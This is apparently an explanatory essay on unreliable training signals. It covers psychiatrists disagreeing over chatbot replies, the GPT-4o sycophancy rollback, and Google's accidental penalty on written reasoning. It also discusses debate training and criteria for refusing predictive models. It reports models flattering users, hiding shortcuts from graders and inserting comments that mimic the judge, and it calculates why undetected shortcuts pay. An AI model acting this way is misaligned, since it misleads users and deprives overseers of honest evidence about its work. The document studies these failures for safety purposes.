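Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A more likely explanation is that some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they never agree, but two scores picked at random from the whole pool would match about half the time, so alpha is negative. The ICC for boundaries is positive, so the psychiatrists on average agreed slightly on which replies were better.

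The six replies the psychiatrists disagreed about most, averaged over all eight factors, all concerned suicide or self-harm. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of a reply's three scores from their mean. Scores of 5, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67.

The averages for whole categories differ less. The spread was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. Replies about hallucinations had a slightly larger spread than those about suicide. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Comparing categories near the two extremes also makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

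### Three clinical outlooks

The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it did little to help. Psychiatrist A's average score was the highest, at 4.19.

Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. B's scores averaged 3.76.

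Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. C's average was the lowest, at 3.64.

The psychiatrists' views on boundaries show how a rater's outlook can affect a score. C wanted the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated the user is or whom they could consult. Few replies did so, and C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

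In Jafari and colleagues' scoring guide, a 5 on the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest scores on those factors, so if C followed the guide, C found the replies safer than the other raters did, but colder and less clear about their limits. Yet because of those high scores, Jafari and colleagues also describe C as seeing the most danger in the replies.

### What a three-person study can establish

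Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that such disagreement can occur, and they ask for replication with other panels. The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot separate an outlook from one person's habits. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every reply only once, so the study cannot show how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier scores, as pathologists often do on borderline moles. The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, but people can find principles afterwards for choices they made on impulse.

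The ICC may have been low because the replies were too similar. Each psychiatrist's average rating for severity of harm was between 3.9 and 4.7, close to "no foreseeable harm". When few replies are dangerous, small differences in judgment make up most of the variation in ratings, and the ICC is low even if the experts could easily tell a dangerous reply from a safe one.

Scores on a scale also differ from the comparisons used to train most reward models. The ICC in the study counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but that difference doesn't affect comparisons. A rater who scores two replies 4 and 3 prefers the same one as a rater who scores them 2 and 1. Using comparisons would help less with boundaries, because C gave nearly every reply the same boundary score. If the replies were paired at random, C's scores would favor neither reply in about 85% of pairs.

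The scoring guide probably also caused some of the disagreement. On boundaries, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI fits neither description.

### Agreement on narrower questions

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the task, that a longer discussion might only have produced conformity, and that there is no correct answer to find. B likewise said that nothing like a blood test exists for a good response.

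The best evidence against this view comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians used a draft scoring guide after little training. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version with 90 conversations. Six clinicians received more training and used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when needed. Alpha was 0.77, and only about 17% of paired ratings differed.

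The conversations and the clinicians also changed between the two trials, so the form and the training may not explain all of the improvement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. The most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one saw best practice where the other saw a high potential for harm.

Other studies suggest that agreement between raters depends on what they are asked to judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether chatbots had given in to simulated emergency patients, and their kappa was 0.94. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies, and their kappa was 0.80 on one factor but only 0.40 on another.

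This evidence shows that experts can agree on whether a chatbot followed a rule, though they may still disagree about the rule itself. Under the VERA-MH guide, failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. This compromise settles the dispute between A and C, so clinicians who apply the guide no longer have to take a side.

### How many psychiatrists would be enough?

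If disagreement were only noise, a company could average it away by hiring more raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula uses single-rater figures, which are in the first column of the table. As a check, the formula gives 0.222 for three raters at 0.087, and the study reports 0.223. For three raters at 0.295, it gives 0.557, and the study reports 0.556.

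To find how many raters would bring the reliability up to 0.8, a common standard for good agreement, the formula can be turned around:

k = 0.8(1 − r) / (0.2r) = 4(1 − r) / r.

Active listening, with an ICC of 0.295, needs about 10 psychiatrists, while boundaries, at 0.087, needs 42. The other six factors need between 11 and 21. Having 42 psychiatrists score the 360 replies on boundaries alone would take 15,120 judgments. The study's margin of error for the boundaries ICC runs from 0.051 to 0.123, so the number of psychiatrists needed could be anywhere from 29 to 75. A different group of three psychiatrists might have produced a figure outside that range.

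A rich company could afford this. The average would then be stable, meaning that a second panel of 42, recruited the same way, would produce similar scores. But a stable average can still match nobody's judgment. Suppose half the panel thinks like A and gives a reply a 4 for boundaries, while the other half thinks like C and gives it a 2. The average is 3, which in the scoring guide means a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still a little too directive. But A's half thinks the chatbot made its role clear enough, and C's half thinks it gave no disclaimer at all.

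The average also depends on whom the company recruits. A panel with 28 psychiatrists like A and 14 like C would give the same reply an average of 3.33, and the reverse mix would give it 2.67. Both averages would be precise, but they would differ only because of who was on the panel.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of scores for each reply. It uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Each run on the same reply can produce a different score, and 32 runs show how much the scores vary. If raters split into two groups that disagree, the scores can form two clusters.

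The researchers compared the model's scores with repeated human ratings of the same replies on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 24% of the replies had received both low and high ratings. Each of the model's scores would have to move by 0.80 points on average to match the spread of human ratings, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same spread for every reply. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the replies that divided people into low and high raters, but also for 38% of those on which people nearly agreed. The model therefore detects some real disagreement, but far from reliably.

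The spread was still useful. When the researchers set aside the 30% of comparisons the model was least certain about, its accuracy rose from 81% to 88% at choosing the more helpful reply and from 74% to 79% at choosing the more harmless one. A chatbot trained with the model scored 74.8 on a standard conversation test, while chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models scored 73.6 and 71.5.

But training a chatbot still requires one number per reply. By default, the researchers average the 32 scores, though other rules can rank replies differently. If two psychiatrists give one reply a 5 and the third gives it a 2, while all three give another reply a 3, the first reply ranks higher by average score and the second ranks higher by worst score. The researchers also tried subtracting part of the spread from the average, which lowers the scores of contested replies. Predicting the spread of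 opinion doesn't show which of these rules is right.

Another approach keeps each rater's judgment and reasons. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that send messages for their users and may reveal private details. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of replies. Each annotator marked whether a reply leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required, chose the better reply and explained the choice. During training, a language model judge read all the annotations for a prompt before scoring the assistant's new replies to it.

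The researchers compared this judge with an ordinary reward model trained on averaged preferences. They called a reply clean if it neither leaked private details nor omitted necessary ones. For one small assistant, the share of clean replies was 19% before training, 26% after training with the reward model and 33% after training with the judge. The judge also did better with the other two assistants.

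These results don't isolate the benefit of preserving disagreement, because the reward model wasn't trained on the written reasons or the labels for omissions. The evaluation also used language models that read human annotations, which may have favored an assistant trained that way.

The judge, a language model, is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance and apply its own best judgment. When annotators conflict, its judgment therefore determines whose view prevails, and it still produces a single score for each comparison. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators may be inherent in the problem rather than noise to average away.

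### Choosing a standard, or rewarding only what can be checked

A company or professional body can also choose a standard before anyone rates a reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

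OpenAI also estimates that replies falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common in real use. That estimate measures compliance with the company's own guides, so the clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the replies improved. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If they rated about half of the replies undesirable, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

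Choosing a standard openly makes someone accountable for it, but doesn't settle who should choose it. OpenAI consulted clinicians but made the final decision itself. The developers of VERA-MH invited public comments, including from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and community health workers may judge replies differently from psychiatrists, and expect that including these groups would make agreement harder to reach.

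The narrowest alternative is to reward only what somebody can check. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) does this for legal questions. Its labels record whether a response attempts the question or states that the supplied documents are insufficient, whether the documents support the response, and whether it is correct and complete. Training on such labels made the reward models up to 25.6 percentage points more accurate at picking the better answer.

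Even these labels involve choices. Franzone and colleagues rank support from the documents above correctness, so an answer that follows a misleading document beats a correct one that the documents don't support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examines another problem with checkable labels. Eight language models checked whether cited sources supported the claims. The models were about equally accurate, but some were more lenient than others, and a chatbot trained against a lenient checker would learn that weak citations are acceptable.

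For a mental health chatbot, the checkable parts might include giving a working crisis number, saying it is an AI, and not describing suicide methods. If the reward covered only these, a chatbot could earn full marks with the kind of cold reply that B thought would drive people away.

### Whether to preserve the disagreement or refuse

Jafari and colleagues want companies to report how well raters agree on each factor and to average scores only where agreement is adequate, rather than refuse to model the ratings altogether. Where agreement is inadequate, experts would state their clinical outlook before rating, and the dataset would keep their ratings separate. Where experts disagree most, the chatbot would behave more cautiously or pass the case to a person. This resembles the third category that Adamson and Welch proposed for disputed moles.

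The main argument for going further is that both methods of preserving disagreement still produce a single number when training begins. A company that records three outlooks and then averages them still trains on a compromise. No later event in the data can show which outlook was right, because a user's recovery or decline happens long after the chat and the company usually doesn't see it. Training also exaggerates small differences in score, as the example of the two camps showed. A company could leave such a score out of training, and developers have withdrawn other training signals.

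A company that refuses to train on psychiatrists' judgments still has a chatbot that suicidal people use. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which Bentley and colleagues put at roughly 1.2 million people. Without the psychiatrists' scores, the replies these people get would depend on the chatbot's general training, including the preferences of raters with no clinical background. If the chatbot declined these conversations, a person in crisis might feel dismissed or miss a referral to help.

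Training on contested judgments can also produce replies that clinicians prefer. Besides OpenAI's results, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that licensed clinicians preferred a model trained on several goals at once over the original model on every dimension they judged. People may agree that many replies are bad even when they disagree about which is best.

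These arguments support refusing particular scores rather than all expert judgment. The averaged boundaries score is the clearest one to refuse, because it has the lowest reliability and a 3 can describe a reply in a way that neither side accepts. A company could drop that score, decide publicly whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI, and directly reward replies that follow that decision. Active listening is better suited to averaging, since about ten psychiatrists would make the score reliable, but the company would still have to check whether the remaining disagreement follows clinical outlooks.

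A randomized trial could compare A's cautious style with B's engaging one and provide evidence that no panel can. A company could randomly assign consenting users to one style or the other and measure how many contact a professional or end up in an emergency room. Psychiatrists would not have to agree on any single reply, but they would have to agree on which outcomes to count.

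## Training signals that AI developers withdrew or declined to use

The psychiatrists' scores were unreliable before anyone trained a chatbot on them, but other signals are informative until training on them makes them misleading. This happened with users' thumbs-up clicks at OpenAI and with the reasoning that Google's models write out before they answer.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, in its usual form, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the effect in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

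Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of reply. Accurate replies make up 60% of the total, and 70% of users give them a thumbs-up. Careless replies make up 35%, and 20% of users like them. The other 5% flatter the user and are wrong, and 90% of users like those. At this stage a thumbs-up is good evidence of quality, because 79% of the replies that get one are accurate.

The company then trains the chatbot to earn thumbs-up clicks, with the same penalty of strength β as in the example of the two camps of clinicians. Training to the optimum multiplies the share of each kind of reply by e^(thumbs-up rate/β), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller β lets the chatbot change more.

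| Training | Accurate | Careless | Flattering and wrong | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% | 5% | 54% |
| Light (β = 0.2) | 78% | 4% | 18% | 72% |
| Moderate (β = 0.1) | 62% | under 1% | 38% | 77% |
| Heavy (β = 0.05) | 18% | under 1% | 82% | 86% |

Light training helps because it mostly removes careless replies. Once those are gone, the chatbot can gain more thumbs-up clicks only by replacing accurate replies with flattering ones. A company that looked only at the last column would pick the worst chatbot. For that chatbot, a thumbs-up is weak evidence against accuracy, because 15% of the replies that get one are accurate, compared with 18% of all its replies.

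Users' tastes don't change in this example. Flattering replies were too rare at the start to do much harm, and training made them common. Checking a signal against good labels before training therefore can't show that it is safe to train on.

### Thumbs-up clicks and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

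OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

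The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the clicks probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up clicks, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the chatbot. These tests missed the problem because all three measures depend on what users like, and thumbs-up clicks were also a training signal. A chatbot that had learned to win approval would do well on all three. Tests that rely on hospital records or arrest data can miss problems for the same reason.

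OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

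OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavior problems block a launch even when user metrics look good. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

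OpenAI withdrew the update but did not reject the training signal. It did not say in either account that it would stop training on feedback clicks, and in the later one it defended them as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Reducing a signal's weight can be the right response. In the table, light training produced a better chatbot than no training. But a company can find the right weight only if it measures accuracy separately. Long-term satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy, because people can be happy for months with a chatbot that flatters them. The sycophancy tests are the more important change. OpenAI could also have removed clicks from the reward and used each thumbs-down only to select replies for staff to examine. That would have kept much of the information without rewarding the chatbot for approval.

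### A penalty applied to written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally penalized this text for shortcuts. A shortcut passes a check without doing the task, as when a program returns the answers a test expects without computing them. The run was small and was not used for any production model.

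According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The fall of 61% exaggerates the change in how often the model mentioned a shortcut. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and mentioning fewer of them.

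In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because rewarding a model for passing checks can teach it to take shortcuts even without the penalty.

A small calculation shows why such a penalty changes what a model discloses more readily than what it does. Suppose an honest attempt passes the check half the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and a shortcut that the grader notices costs 2. The grader notices 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 10% of those it doesn't. The average rewards are

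- honest attempt: 0.5
- shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- shortcut, not mentioned: 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

Training therefore favors shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. A grader that reacts to wording could also penalize a model that considered a shortcut, wrote that taking it would be wrong, and then did the task properly.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue for keeping this text readable in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an overview from Google DeepMind's safety team. On a hard task, a model has to work through the problem in writing to get the right answer, so the text should contain information about what the model is doing. Researchers can use the text to investigate suspicious behavior, and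 monitoring systems can check it for signs of trouble.

A model's written reasoning can be a second source of evidence about its conduct, but only if it stays independent of the reward. Shah and Farquhar concede that the reasoning often misrepresents how a model reached its answer, mostly on easy tasks where the model didn't need to reason in writing. They are preparing for a time when nobody can monitor models by reading their reasoning.

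Google's refusal covers only the model's reasoning, so the company can still penalize a shortcut that shows up in the finished work. It gives up the chance to train away a bad plan by penalizing the sentence that reveals it, but the accident suggests that such training would often remove only the sentence and leave the plan. The policy may not be enough to keep bad plans visible in the reasoning, however. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to write safer-looking reasoning even when training grades only its final output.

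The argument for refusing is stronger for written reasoning than for thumbs-up clicks. Clicks are one of several rough guides to quality, and a company with good tests can give them a small weight. Written reasoning is useful mainly as evidence, and even a small penalty on it rewards a model for leaving things out.

### Better graders instead of refusal

One could object that the grader was at fault and that developers should build a better one instead of refusing the signal. The calculation above partly supports this. If the grader noticed 30% of unmentioned shortcuts instead of 10%, such a shortcut would earn 0.4 points on average, less than an honest attempt.

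In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a language model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and its votes set the reward. The researchers had the right answers but, in these runs, used them only for measurement.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the table. The model learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments made to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

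In the debate version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The same model acted as solver and critic. The solver's reward was r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. The judge maintained about the same accuracy for much longer, and the solver kept its gains as training continued. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

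The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, although letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. Some critics trained with the weaker judge invented quotations.

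Some plausible improvements to the grader made results worse. Showing the judge two solutions side by side let the solver exploit it faster than showing it one, and asking the solver to number its steps lowered peak accuracy. A developer without the right answers might have adopted either change.

Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they warn that when no answer is clearly correct, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. Debate can help a judge notice a mistake it would have missed, but it can't settle whether a chatbot should remind a suicidal user that it is an AI, because the psychiatrists who disagreed about that had not overlooked anything.

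Baum (2026) raises a more general objection in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, arguing that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to break rules undetected, and that further training can make a model better at evading the monitor. In the calculation, a grader that catches 30% of unmentioned shortcuts is good enough, but if further training lowers that rate below 25%, the shortcut becomes worthwhile again. The debate results show that a grader can remain effective for a whole training run, but not that it will remain effective against a more capable model.

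When a developer grades finished work and can check some of it independently, improving the graders is therefore a reasonable alternative to refusing to train on their grades. But better graders are a poor reason to start grading a model's written reasoning, because that would risk losing one of the few ways to find out whether the graders are working.

### Evidence that a signal is safe to optimize

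Zhou and Tao (2026) conclude in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that developers need to check a model's behavior separately, because a monitor used in training can show almost no sign of trouble whether or not the bad behavior has stopped.

OpenAI could test thumbs-up clicks as a training signal by training several copies of a chatbot with different weights on the clicks, including zero. It could then ask each copy the same questions twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changed to suit the user. A weight would be acceptable if that copy changed its answers no more often than the zero-weight copy and experts who didn't know the weights found its replies at least as good. The test would stay useful only as long as nobody trained a chatbot to pass it.

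For written reasoning, developers would need tasks where they can detect shortcuts without reading the reasoning, for example by running a program on test cases the model never saw. They could then compare training runs with and without the penalty. The penalty would have to reduce the total number of shortcuts without raising the share the model leaves unmentioned. In Google's accidental run, the total and the unmentioned share both rose.

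Either test would have to cover more training than the developer plans to use. In the mathematics experiment, even the judge alone improved the solver at first, so a short trial would have made the judge look safe. A pass would also apply only to the model and grader tested. A more capable model would need a new trial, because a wider gap between model and judge led to faster exploitation.

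## Criteria for deciding when to refuse

A child-welfare agency can't undo the effects of a bad risk score on real families, so it has to decide whether the target is fit to predict before using the score. Researchers have published several standards for that decision, and the strictest puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the model.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization as a category, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. An example is a college admitting applicants by the first-year grades a model predicts for them. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score would not count, because it involves no machine learning. Training a model to imitate admissions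 officers would not count either, because the model copies past judgments instead of predicting an outcome.

The researchers read 387 news articles, papers, reports and descriptions of modeling contests, and found 47 applications that seemed to fit the definition. They studied eight closely, choosing ones with serious consequences, wide use and enough documentation. Three were COMPAS (a commercial risk score for courts), Allegheny County's child-welfare tool and Optum's care-management software. The others rated job applicants, students at risk of dropping out, borrowers, Facebook users at risk of suicide, and buyers of life insurance.

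They raise seven objections:

1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
2. The target differs from the construct, as arrests differ from crimes.
3. The training data don't match the people the model will judge. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool.
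4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
5. Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance. When groups have different rates of the outcome, a calibrated model can't give them equal false positive rates, and adjusting it doesn't change why the rates differ.
6. People need a way to contest decisions, but explanations and appeals use up the savings that made the model attractive.
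7. People adapt to the model. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients likely to gain the most years of life, which would have weakened patients' incentive to protect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues found that all seven of their objections applied to all eight applications, but their evidence was uneven. They had concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the 22, while the life-insurance score has none. The researchers also drew their objections from past controversies and chose applications with enough documentation to criticize, so a good fit was likely. They showed that the same problems recur, but not that every such system has all seven.

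Wang and colleagues conclude from this pattern that people should consider any such system "illegitimate by default" unless its developer justifies how it avoids the flaws. Their rubric turns each objection into two to five questions, 27 in total, that developers should answer before anyone uses the model. Normal Tech's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a plain-language account of the research, also recommends the rubric to activists who want to challenge a model in their community.

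The standard is stricter for some uses than for others. A travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation and sends those people advertisements fits the definition but does little harm when its predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden such as jail instead of offering an opportunity.

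The definition also leaves out several of the cases in which labels have failed. Amsterdam's Smart Check copied employees' judgments, a melanoma classifier copies pathologists' diagnoses, and a reward model scores replies instead of people. Police forecasts of crime by neighborhood also fall outside the definition, even if they come from the same arrest records as a pretrial score. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) has a wider scope, covering any method that picks the best decision according to a numerical objective. The six neglected problems it describes include mislabeling and mismeasurement, and the habit of treating an "optimal" result as a justification in itself.

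### Validity before fairness

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sets at least three requirements for a justified model. The model must be valid, meaning that it predicts what people think it predicts, fit the values of the people it affects, and be reliable across time and circumstances. The paper treats validity as a prerequisite for fairness, because if a score doesn't measure danger, equal error rates on that score don't show that a court treats dangerous and harmless people correctly.

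Coston and colleagues criticize checklists that ask whether a team has completed every step before releasing a model. Such checklists start from the premise that the team will release it, which encourages people to dismiss doubts. Coston and colleagues propose a written discussion of whether a model belongs in the setting at all. The participants describe the decision, examine the target, explain why each feature should be related to the target, compare the training population with the people the model will judge, and weigh any weaknesses against the expected benefits.

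In the most useful part, participants say what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. A call screener might ask whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Participants then list the outcomes on file, such as another hotline call, and say for which families these would differ from the oracle's answer. They also say whether the agency's own decision changes the outcome. If a team can't agree on what to ask the oracle, it hasn't yet defined the construct it wants to predict, and more data won't define it.

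Coston and colleagues offered this as a sketch and had not yet tried it in an agency. They also say a model that passes the discussion needs further justification.

Jacobs and Wallach give ways to check a measure once a team has named the construct it is meant to capture. One is to repeat the measurement when nothing should have changed. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model meant to measure teaching. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the jump was good evidence against the score.

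Another check compares a measure with other measures of the same thing, but this can mislead. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, and the agreement would only show that they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, and treat validity as a matter of degree. A claim that a tool has been "validated" is therefore incomplete without the intended use and the comparison.

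A team without a better measure can still look for signs that a model has learned the wrong thing. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a model predicts its target better than something it should not be predicting. In one example, a model trained to predict law students' first-year grades from test scores and college grades had an AUC of 0.63 for first-year grades but 0.89 for whether a student was White. COMPAS scores had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25.

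Coston's formal test compares the sizes of the errors after recalibrating the scores for each outcome. The law school model passed for gender but not for race, and COMPAS failed for both age and race, though very narrowly for race. These results need some caution because the test uses log loss, the same −ln P penalty used to train reward models. In the law school data, 93% of students were White, so guessing 93% for everyone gives an average penalty of only 0.25. For a trait that half the students have, the best uniform guess gives 0.69. Recalibration alone does not remove the advantage of a lopsided split, so the AUCs, which don't depend on how common a trait is, are better evidence.

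Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, since the sample may be too small. If the failure persists with plenty of data, she recommends reconsidering the choice of target, and whether the task suits prediction at all, before tuning the model. Passing the test doesn't show that the target is good, because a score could predict re-arrest much better than race or age and still measure crime poorly.

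### Seven questions in order

An organization can combine these standards into one test. The order matters because it is hard to judge a model's expected benefits before knowing what the label measures.

1. Is there a fact for the label to record? Obermeyer and colleagues recommend writing down the ideal target before touching the data. If well-informed people would still disagree with every fact in front of them, someone has to choose a standard.
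2. Does a second source of truth exist, at least for a sample? If not, could the organization create one by examining people at random?
3. Can anyone check a correction? This takes independently measured cases that played no part in making the correction.
4. Does the error fall on identifiable people, or is it random?
5. Will use of the model distort future labels?
6. How grave are mistakes, and can anyone reverse them?
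7. What will the organization use instead?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes, refusal is premature, and the organization should repair the label or change the target. The Partnership on AI's two conditions for pretrial tools correspond to the questions about a second source and a checkable correction.

If any of the three answers is no, the organization doesn't know how wrong its model is, and the other four answers determine how much that matters. The travel agency can go ahead. But an organization should refuse if the likely errors fall on particular people, do serious or lasting harm, and feed into later labels, unless whatever it would use instead does worse on the same questions.

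### The cases compared

The first table covers what the labels can support.

| Target | Is there a fact to record? | Second source of truth | Can anyone check a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celiac test results | Yes, whether the patient has the disease | Tests on patients who don't look ill, which the team could not arrange | Not without those tests |
| Health-care spending | Yes, how ill the patient is | Blood tests and medical records | Yes, for recorded illness |
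| New arrests | Yes, whether the defendant commits a crime | Surveys of victims and offenders | For group averages, not for individual defendants |
| "Investigation worthy" welfare applications | Partly: errors are facts, but suspicion is a judgment | Random checks | Yes, if investigators record specific facts |
| Foster placement or a new hotline report | Mostly, though neglect involves judgment | Hospital visits for injuries | Partly, because most neglect leaves no hospital record |
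| Melanoma diagnoses | Yes, but surgery prevents anyone from seeing it | None for an individual mole | Not for an individual mole |
| Psychiatrists' scores for chatbot replies | Not on disputed points such as disclaimers | None on those points | Only whether raters agree |
| Thumbs-up clicks | Yes for accuracy, less so for helpfulness | Expert ratings and tests for flattery | Yes |
| Penalties on a model's written reasoning | Yes, whether the model took a shortcut | Test cases hidden from the model | Yes, by comparing training runs |

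The second table covers what depends on the labels, and how each case turned out.

| Target | Who bears the error | Does use distort later labels? | Mistakes | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celiac test results | Patients who don't look ill | Yes, if only flagged patients get tests | A late diagnosis | Doctors' judgment | The team dropped the model |
| Health-care spending | Black patients | Yes, extra care changes spending | Missed help, which later enrollment can partly make up | A count of active chronic conditions | Researchers replaced the target; the effect on practice is unclear |
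| New arrests | Varies by offense and place | Yes, jailed defendants leave no label | Needless jail or a preventable crime | Judges who read the same records | Two public refusals, but dozens of jurisdictions use the PSA |
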